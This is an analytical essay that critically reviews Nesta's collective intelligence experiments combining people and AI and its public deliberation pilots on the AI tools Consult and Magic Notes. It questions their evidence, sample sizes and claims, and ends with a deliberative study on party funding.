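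Delegation did help after a failure. When the researchers introduced a surprise second game, people whose delegated groups had failed raised their contributions. Groups that had failed while playing for themselves tended to contribute less than those that had succeeded, though there were only seven such groups. A plan made in advance may well protect co-operation from bad feeling, but it can't be adjusted. The 2025 study used smaller groups and a lower risk, so it does not simply overturn the first one, but it does make "delegate to AI" poor general advice.

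### Gains that owed little to AI

Some of the programme's most striking improvements came from simpler tools. Hong Kong Baptist University worked with a charity that collects unsold bread from a chain of 240 bakeries, 90% of which close within half an hour of each other. Charity staff normally give each volunteer a fixed route, without knowing which shops have sold out. The university's platform, Breadline, showed volunteers how much bread each shop had left and let them claim shops and choose their own routes. Over 12 outings, 87 volunteers made 280 pickups and saved 3,671 loaves, about 42 per volunteer.

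According to Nesta, Breadline volunteers collected over four times as much food per person as volunteers under the usual system. This is plausible because they could see which shops had nothing to collect and avoid wasted trips. But they also came through a different recruitment channel, which may explain part of the difference. Whatever gain the platform produced came from sharing information, and Nesta's account does not mention any AI.

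Unanimous AI, a company in San Francisco, tested its own product on Labour and Conservative supporters who disagreed about Brexit. In a "swarm", each person uses an on-screen magnet to pull a shared puck towards one of several options, sees where the others are pulling it, and adjusts. Four groups of 8 to 20 people ranked government priorities this way. They also ranked them individually, and the researchers combined those rankings by two older methods, a majority vote that counted only first choices and a Borda count that gave points for every place in the ranking. Participants then ranked the three resulting lists from 1 (most satisfying) to 3 (least satisfying).

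The clearest differences came on a list of political issues that included immigration and income inequality. Participants gave the swarm's list an average of 1.73, the Borda list 1.82 and the majority list 2.24, where lower is better. A separate group of 170 people who had not taken part slightly preferred the Borda list, at 1.77 to the swarm's 1.85. The swarm therefore did not clearly beat Borda, a points system that needs only pen and paper. Majority voting did badly, as one would expect, because it counts only first choices.

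CitizenLab, a Belgian company, had planned to test whether language software could help city officials deal with residents' ideas, but it did not finish the test in time. Meanwhile, it added reply templates and a way to assign each idea to a civil servant, and the share of ideas that received a response rose from 35% to 84%. Most of the officials it interviewed preferred better manual tools to automated ones and wanted to feel in control, much like the players in Brussels. The software showed some promise in grouping similar ideas. It brought out themes that officials had missed because they were fitting every suggestion into existing plans.

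### Sharing a task with a machine

The Humanitarian OpenStreetMap Team, a charity that maps places for disaster relief, ran a more direct trial of people working with AI. It randomly gave 24 beginners and 48 experienced mappers either the usual editing tool or one in which AI outlined buildings on satellite images for a person to accept or reject. They mapped buildings in San Francisco and rural Uganda in one-hour sessions.

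Beginners produced 82% more data with the AI tool. The quality hardly changed, so the map gained more poor data, and the extra volume slowed the people who check new entries. Experienced mappers became slower and less accurate. Bo Percival, the charity's technology director, attributed this to the effort of unlearning old habits and expected it to pass. He may be right, but the sessions lasted only an hour, which was too short to test his explanation.

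Samurai Labs, a Polish company, hoped that people would do better than its existing chatbot, James, which had cut personal attacks on one online forum by 20% by asking users to be kinder. In the new experiment, AI scanned conversations across Reddit for six months and alerted 20 volunteers to attacks, and the volunteers wrote the replies. The replies were so repetitive that some users accused the volunteers of being bots. Many volunteers dropped out, and some found the work distressing.

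The company concluded that a bot working alone was more efficient, but the comparison was unfair. James had spent eight months in one forum, where even people who disliked him got used to him, whereas the volunteers were strangers interrupting conversations all over the site. Samurai Labs later built a tool that still combines people and AI by suggesting actions to moderators who already know their community.

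People also work with AI by labelling the data it learns from. The University of Southampton paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to pick out names and places in tweets about three hurricanes. It randomly assigned them to low, medium or high pay. The lowest-paid workers did at least as much work as the others and submitted significantly fewer answers that were clearly false or unfinished. Nesta suggested that the lowest-paid had to do more to earn the same money, or that money weakened workers' wish to help. Both explanations are harder to accept because workers did not know the specific amounts on offer, and a disaster agency would be unwise to cut pay on this evidence.

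Spotlab, in Madrid, had much better results with unpaid participants. It built a game in which players look for signs of malaria and other diseases in microscope images, and over 1,000 schoolchildren took part in workshops. An AI model trained on the players' answers was right 93% of the time, about as often as medical professionals. Combining around 20 players' answers per image was enough to match an expert, because players made different mistakes but tended to agree on the correct answer. The Red Cross volunteers in Cameroon had struggled with a dull labelling task, whereas Spotlab gave its players examples to learn from and points to win, and did not rely on any single player's answers.

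### Are people and AI better together?

In 2021 Nesta said that the Centre's work rested on the premise that human and machine intelligence combined are "more powerful than either in isolation". *The Future of Minds and Machines*, by Berditchevskaia and Baeck, had explored how AI could strengthen groups in 2020. Testing the premise requires measuring how well people do alone, how well the machine does alone, and how well they do together. Few of the experiments measured all three. The mapping trial did not include a test of the AI mapping alone, and the Samurai Labs experiment had no volunteers working without AI.

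The Brussels game came closest to testing the premise, and its results point against it. Groups made up entirely of agents succeeded 87% of the time, and mixed groups did about as well as people alone. However, the numbers are too small to be conclusive, and people had chosen the agents.

The best support comes from two experiments by the Institute of Cognitive Sciences and Technologies in Rome. One used 1,500 cases from a website where doctors suggest diagnoses for each other's patients. Doctors word the same diagnosis in many ways, so the institute built software that matched their answers to a standard medical vocabulary and combined them, without making any diagnoses itself. Individual doctors were right 57.5% of the time, while the combined answers of ten doctors were right up to 92% of the time.

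The other experiment was about herding, people's tendency to follow the majority. Participants had to pick the image with the most sharks. Working alone, 47 out of 100 people got it right. Only 8 out of 32 groups of five (25%) did when members could see one another's choices, because they copied each other too soon. When software encouraged people to keep exploring all the options and strengthened the majority view only later, 13 out of 24 groups (54%) got it right.

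In these experiments, software helped most when it carried information between people or combined their judgements, and less when it took over part of one person's task. This pattern is tentative because it comes from a handful of small studies. It fits the idea of collective intelligence rather well, but it is narrower than the premise.

Nesta conceded that recent studies had shown AI-only teams often outperforming teams of people and AI, and that this seemed true of some of its own experiments. It argued that co-operative systems are still worth developing because AI carries serious risks and many people worry about leaving its design to technologists alone. This is a different argument, about who should have a say, and it could be right even where adding people makes the results worse. Peach's foreword to the same publication kept to the original claim and called the combination of AI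 and human collective intelligence "powerful".

AI has improved greatly since the grantees did this work, so people's advantage has probably shrunk where they added value by doing what software could not. The case for giving people a say does not depend on that advantage. In the 2025 study, people hit the target more reliably by themselves but recovered better from failure when they had delegated to agents. Those agents still followed rules that participants had set in advance, so the study provides little evidence about working with a modern AI model.

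### The case for more money

Peach concluded that the field needed far more funding. When she and Grobbink announced the first grants, they contrasted "seemingly limitless funding" for AI with the little that went to collective intelligence, and Peach repeated the point in her 2021 foreword. In a Nesta press release, she said that redirecting "a tiny percentage" of AI's resources could radically improve democracies, strengthen disaster relief and help bring human rights abusers to justice. When Wellcome and the other funders joined the second round, she told Nesta's press office that this was a sign of growing interest but the sums remained small.

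In the 2020 report, Grobbink and Peach wrote that the first major funder to put £10 million into the field could make a lasting impact on it. They hoped that foundations and UK Research and Innovation, the main public funder of British research, would fill the funding gap. Nesta's three rounds of grants totalled at most £830,000. The closest thing to a large fund mentioned in the report was a €6 million one from the European Commission.

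The gap between the two budgets does not prove that the smaller one deserves more. Companies invest in AI because they expect to sell it, and Peach and Grobbink never estimated what an extra pound would achieve in either field. There is still a reasonable argument for public and charitable money, because private investors are likely to neglect work that offers little prospect of large profits, such as improving public debate or rescuing bread, even when it is worth doing.

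The experiments make a stronger case for a larger fund than the comparison with AI does, because so many were too small to produce clear results. HURIDOCS, a human rights organisation, tested a search tool on five people. The Behavioural Insights Team wanted to improve teachers' feedback on maths homework, but only 2% of teachers on the website used the feedback feature. A study of support groups for people with diabetes had held three of its six planned meetings by July 2021. Grants of £20,000 or £30,000 pay for pilots, and a £10 million fund could have repeated the promising ones with enough people to give a clear answer. In October 2021 Nesta reported that the UK still had no large fund dedicated to the field. Nesta's own third round of grants was less than a fifth the size of its second.

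## Letting the public judge AI tools in public services

In January 2025 the British government published its AI Opportunities Action Plan, and the prime minister hoped that AI would cut paperwork in social care. That December, Peach said in a Nesta press release that the government's plan was "bound to fail unless there's public support for AI in public services". In *Giving the public a seat at the table on AI decision*, she wrote that the technology might be ready but the "social license" to use it, meaning the public's acceptance, was missing.

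Her remedy is to ask people about one tool at a time. In Nepal and Cameroon, the Centre involved people while developers were still building a tool. Nesta says this has become harder because a handful of companies now make the AI models underneath most tools. A council or government department still decides whether to use a tool and on what conditions, so the Centre now tries to give the public a say in that decision.

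Peach's evidence that consent is missing comes from a poll of 2,050 UK adults, which the polling company Opinium ran for the Centre on 19–21 November 2025. Asked to choose between two views, 41% leaned towards keeping AI out of the public sector because it is dangerous or unproven, and 29% towards adopting it widely. More people supported than opposed AI in the NHS, transport and education. In social care 29% supported it and 34% opposed it, and net support was lower still in defence and policing. Asked what should count for more in judging a tool, 46% chose public support and 18% chose money. Better evidence might satisfy those among the 41% who think AI is unproven but not dangerous.

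Nesta has published two figures for the share of people who trust the public sector to use AI responsibly. The press release gives 40%, while Nesta's *Five essential insights for public sector managers on AI and public trust*, which Peach wrote with Berditchevskaia, gives 23% and attributes it to the Opinium poll. Neither gives the full question or the share of people who were neutral. The higher figure may have come from the Centre's own workshops, where 34% of 144 people in one pilot and 46% of 136 in the other said at the start that they had this trust, an average of 40%. If so, the press release presented the views of paid participants as those of the country. A similar question from the Office for National Statistics supports the lower figure. ONS (2025) found that 29% of adults in Great Britain trusted the government to use AI for some of its tasks, while 43% did not.

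### From technical assessment to label

The Centre's answer to this distrust is the AI Social Readiness Assessment. It is a form of deliberative polling, which means polling people while they learn about and discuss a subject. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of advanced technology, paid for the pilots. Nesta's *The AI Social Readiness process* describes the main steps:

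1. An independent AI expert reviews the tool against a standard list of risks, using material such as pilot evaluations and the developer's technical documents. The seven risks are unfair outcomes, inaccuracy, loss of privacy, results that nobody can explain, decline over time, manipulation and environmental cost.
2. The Centre uses the review to write short videos about the tool. Its own staff, an AI expert and the developer check the scripts. The videos about AI in general stay the same for every tool.
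3. Groups of about eight people watch the videos, discuss them and answer polls in a session of about three and a half hours.
4. The Centre combines the polls from all the groups and looks for common themes in what people said, partly with the help of AI.
5. It publishes the Advisory Label, a short summary of the ratings, concerns and recommendations, with a full report and the developer's reply.

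The sessions run on the Centre's Zeitgeist software. Participants see the same videos and polls whether they sit round a table with a tablet each or join online by video call. A facilitator guides each group. Participants first answer questions about themselves and their attitudes, then learn what AI is and rate how much its risks worry them. They then find out how the public service works now and what the tool would do. Next, they learn about the tool's benefits, its risks and the developer's precautions, and choose up to three safeguards. They have nine discussions of 5 to 12 minutes each, so they spend at most about half the session talking to each other.

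Participants answer some questions at both the start and the end of the session, such as whether they trust the public sector to use AI responsibly. Only those answers can show a change of mind, because participants rate the tool itself just once, after hearing about it, and rate the seven risks first for AI in general and later for the particular tool. A drop in concern about the risks may just mean that note-taking software sounds less alarming than "AI".

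### Consult and Magic Notes

The Centre tried the process on two tools in 2025, with 18 workshops for each. The government's Incubator for AI (i.AI), the Centre's partner on the assessment, built Consult. It uses a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, to find themes in people's written responses to government consultations, and officials decide which themes to use. Magic Notes, from the social enterprise Beam, records and transcribes a social worker's meeting and writes a summary, which the social worker corrects before it goes into the case file.

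Nesta's *How does the public feel about AI analysing UK government consultation responses?* gives the results for Consult, and its *How does the public feel about social workers using AI?* gives the results for Magic Notes. Peach wrote both with Berditchevskaia and Esther Moss, the Centre's product design lead.

| | Consult | Magic Notes |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 144 members of the public | 101 members of the public, 36 care users |
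| Felt positive about its use | 60% | 83% |
| Valued its benefits | 71% | 87% |
| Were comfortable with the level of risk | 42% | 72% |
| Thought the benefits outweighed the risks | 45% | 74% |
| Thought it would benefit the service | 67% | 86% |
| Were satisfied with the present service | 27% | 13% |
| Trusted the public sector on AI, before and after | 34%, then 45% | 46%, then 58% |

The figures for Magic Notes come from the 101 members of the public, except those on trust, which include the care users.

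Magic Notes scored higher on every rating. Its participants thought social care was in a worse state, and many sympathised with overworked social workers. They had also heard that 93% of the social workers in Beam's pilots valued the tool and wanted to keep it, which strongly influenced their discussions. But they already trusted the public sector more, so differences between the two groups of participants may partly explain the gap in ratings.

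Participants liked that Consult did a limited job and left decisions to officials. Nesta concluded that most people were comfortable with this use of AI, which is a generous reading, since only 42% were comfortable with the level of risk and 34% were not. More than three-quarters were still concerned that someone could manipulate the results by feeding the tool misleading material, even after hearing i.AI's plans to prevent this. They were also unconvinced by its plans on environmental impact. Some doubted that the tool could recognise slang or sarcasm. Many groups disliked the tool's dependence on OpenAI, an American company, because they worried about political bias, rising prices and access to government data.

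Nesta recommended that i.AI deal with manipulation and environmental cost, consider other AI models, and include development and maintenance in its claims about savings. It advised departments to check more responses by hand on sensitive subjects, tell people they were using AI, and watch whether fewer people took part in consultations. i.AI accepted the recommendations. It promised tests in which experts would try to manipulate Consult, and said it could switch models, though OpenAI's had performed best so far. It also said one recent consultation had cost less than £240 in fees to OpenAI, but that figure leaves out the cost of the people who build and maintain the tool. i.AI hoped to publish more of those costs later.

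The most common worry about Magic Notes was inaccuracy, which concerned 47%. People thought the software might mishear strong accents and that busy social workers might stop checking its summaries. They had reservations about using it with children or victims of abuse, and wanted to know what would happen if someone refused to be recorded. They also asked who would benefit from the time saved. One participant, a manager, admitted that their first thought was to give each social worker five extra cases.

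Care users raised many of the same points but were more likely to mention mistakes in the notes social workers already take. They also wanted to help test the tool and review its summaries. Of the 36 care users, 75% felt positive about Magic Notes, compared with 83% of the public. Nesta found no statistically significant differences between the two groups' poll answers, but this is weak evidence that they agree because there were so few care users. On a simple test of the percentages, the gap would have had to be about twice as large to be significant.

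Nesta asked Beam to involve care users in future evaluations, offer repeat training and find ways to make social workers review summaries properly. It also recommended that councils carry out spot checks, plan for people who do not consent, and monitor the effect on waiting lists. Beam welcomed the recommendations and said much of the work was already under way. For example, each part of a summary links to the recording, and social workers can dictate their notes afterwards when recording would be inappropriate. The links make checking easier but do not ensure that anyone does it. Beam encourages spot checks, but councils have to organise them.

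### How much the ratings can show

Nesta credits the process with raising trust by 11 percentage points in the Consult pilot and 12 in the Magic Notes pilot. Neither pilot had a control group, so it is hard to say what caused the increase. The videos and discussions may have raised trust, but so may being paid £70 or £90 to spend a friendly afternoon with attentive hosts. Participants rated the experience about 9 out of 10 for enjoyment. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies*, a similar exercise from October 2025, compared its participants with control groups. The Centre also measured trust only on the day, so the increase may not have lasted.

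Peach and Berditchevskaia made one comparison, between online and in-person sessions. Nesta's *We tested deliberation's biggest assumption. It didn't hold up* reports on 36 workshops with 280 people, randomly assigned. (It gives somewhat different dates and cities from the pilot reports, but these appear to be the same workshops.) People enjoyed meeting in person slightly more, rating it 9.26 out of 10 against 8.75 online. There was no significant difference in how they rated the discussion or in how far their attitudes moved, which averaged 0.39 points on a five-point scale. This is useful to anyone choosing the cheaper format, but it does not show what caused the movement, because both formats used the same videos and facilitators. The discussion ratings also averaged 4.76 out of 5, which left little room for a difference to appear.

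Participants also relied on the developers for information. The evidence about Magic Notes, including the 93% approval among social workers that participants found so persuasive, came mainly from surveys and interviews in more than 50 council pilots and from tests by Beam's engineers. Beam and i.AI checked the scripts about their own tools, and each had a member of staff on the project's advisory group. Developers need to correct factual mistakes, and the Centre had an outside expert assess each tool, registered its research plan in advance and added an expert question-and-answer session to half of the Magic Notes workshops. The Centre also tells officials to use the label alongside technical evaluations. But an expert who works from the developer's evidence cannot make up for missing tests, and Nesta's "independent social assurance" is too strong a phrase for the process.

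Peach has described the assessment as a way of "helping people to overcome initial concerns". That aim is in some tension with letting the public judge, because a good assessment of a bad tool should increase concern. A report publicised by the Oxford Internet Institute also called for public engagement on AI, but argued that the government must first ensure AI systems deserve trust through thorough safety testing and proportionate regulation. Peach and Berditchevskaia partly agree, advising managers to explain how they have reduced the risks and warning that merely promoting AI may put people off.

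The participants' strongest demand was for human checking, which 85% chose as a safeguard for Consult and 89% for Magic Notes. Independent research supports this demand. In *What do the public think about artificial intelligence note-taking tools in social*, Meers, Leishman and colleagues (2026) reported an experiment with 1,102 carers in England. Each carer read about a social worker's visit to a man or woman called Alex. The researchers randomly varied whether the social worker typed the notes, used AI and checked its summary, or used AI without checking.

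Carers rated unchecked AI notes much lower than typed ones on almost every measure of fairness. Checked AI notes did about as well as typed ones on five of the nine measures, including whether the social worker had enough information for a fair decision. They did worse on privacy and on whether the process treated Alex as a person. Carers who thought the process respected privacy outnumbered those who disagreed by 52.5 percentage points for typed notes and by 15.3 for checked AI notes. Nesta's ratings could not show these differences because its participants did not rate the same meeting with and without AI. However, the carers read only a few paragraphs and had no chance to ask about safeguards.

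The Ada Lovelace Institute interviewed 39 social workers in 17 councils about AI transcription tools, according to Eichler (2026), in *Call for stronger governance of AI transcription in social work*. Some spent a few minutes checking the tools' output and others spent hours, wrote the institute's Parker (2026), in *Scribe and prejudice?*. They had caught serious errors, including false reports that someone was having suicidal thoughts. The study was not specific to Magic Notes, so these errors may have come from other tools. Still, the Nesta participants who doubted that overworked staff would check everything had identified a real problem without technical training. They could not have known how common it was, because there were no independent, systematic evaluations of the different tools. The institute called existing approaches to evaluation "limited and light-touch", according to Local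 Government Lawyer's *AI transcription tools in social work introducing new risks to people*.

### What the labels have changed

More than 100 councils were already piloting Magic Notes when the Centre asked the public about it. Several groups objected that the discussion should have come first, and Nesta passed this on as advice to consult the public before deciding on deployment. In the Opinium poll, 27% wanted consultation while a tool was in testing and 28% after the trial but before full use. One advantage of consulting during the pilots is that there are some results to discuss, but people who are consulted only once a tool is in wide use have little power to stop it.

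Magic Notes has continued to spread. Newcastle City Council's *Magic Notes* records a pilot followed by a 12-month contract, and Social Enterprise UK's *Public backs use of Beam’s AI tool in social care* reports that 65,000 practitioners in over 200 organisations now use it. Councils adopted the tool while more people opposed AI in social care than supported it. This counts against Peach's suggestion that weak public support might be holding the technology up, and against the stronger claim that adoption is bound to fail without that support. A softer version of her argument is easier to defend, because Parker warns that one well-publicised error could make the whole sector abandon transcription tools, and public goodwill might matter a great deal then.

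The labels' only known effects are on the developers. Nesta says both accepted every recommendation, though this doesn't mean they carried them all out, and some recommendations described work they had already begun. Beam has also used the results for publicity. Its chief customer officer said 86% of the public and of people who use social care thought Magic Notes would benefit the service, but the 86% in Nesta's report came from the 101 members of the public alone. Nesta names no council or department that bought, changed or rejected a tool because of a label. In December 2025 it said it was working on assessments of other tools, but its summary of the project lists only these two.

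The labels have no pass mark, so officials who wanted to use one would have to decide what counts as a good result. Nesta wrote that the ratings "suggest overall public satisfaction" with both tools, although only 45% thought Consult's benefits outweighed its risks.

A label can also go out of date. Nesta says that a developer must seek the public's approval again after a significant change, such as removing the human check or letting Magic Notes recommend who should receive care. A new AI model counts as significant only if it makes the tool worse, for instance less accurate. This is practical, since nobody could hold 18 workshops for every update, but it relies on developers to report their own changes. Beam's reply already described a recent feature that goes beyond taking notes, though not as far as recommending care, by letting Magic Notes refer to council policies and national guidance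 in a case note.

### The same method applied to party funding

The Centre's next large deliberative polling study, for the Electoral Commission, was about party funding and trust in politics, not AI. In February 2026, 72 people, slightly fewer than the 80 Nesta had planned, took part in nine online workshops on Zeitgeist. One group was for 16- and 17-year-olds, and another spoke Welsh. New Citizen Project, a consultancy, led the design of the sessions and their content. The Centre ran the sessions, analysed the results and led the writing of Nesta's *A roadmap for rebuilding public trust in politics* (June 2026). Peach was one of eight people on the joint project team.

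Participants divided ten points among six possible reforms three times during the session. This tested changes in opinion better than the AI pilots did, because people answered the same question about the same proposals each time. Public funding of parties rose from 13% of the points to 14%, then to 22%, the same share as a limit on donations. Closing loopholes received 21% and larger fines 19%. Participants were surprised that the maximum fine was only £20,000, and 81% wanted it raised. The share who said they knew nothing or hardly anything about political finance fell from 59% to 9%.

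Almost all of the increase in support for public funding came after participants learned how the United States, Ireland and South Australia fund politics. South Australia had just banned nearly all private donations. Nesta thinks this example persuaded people, and it may well be right, but no group saw a different set of examples, so the result may reflect the choice of examples as much as what people would think after learning about the subject more broadly. The Commission approved the material for factual accuracy and supplied one of the speakers, even though one question was whether it should do more to check donations.

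The sample leaned heavily towards Green voters, who made up 32% of it, while Reform UK voters made up 8%. Nesta disclosed this and repeated the analysis without the Green voters, and public funding still rose from 11% to 20%. This suggests that the direction of the change didn't depend on Green voters, but it doesn't correct for the shortage of Reform voters.

Nesta found that 93% of participants agreed trust would improve if their own top three reforms went ahead. It reported this as agreement that trust could be rebuilt through a combination of donation limits, closed loopholes, larger fines and more public funding, but participants had different top threes. In a rough comparison, left-leaning participants preferred donation limits and public funding, while right-leaning ones preferred closing loopholes and raising fines, so a government that adopted all four could not count on 93% of them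 to approve.
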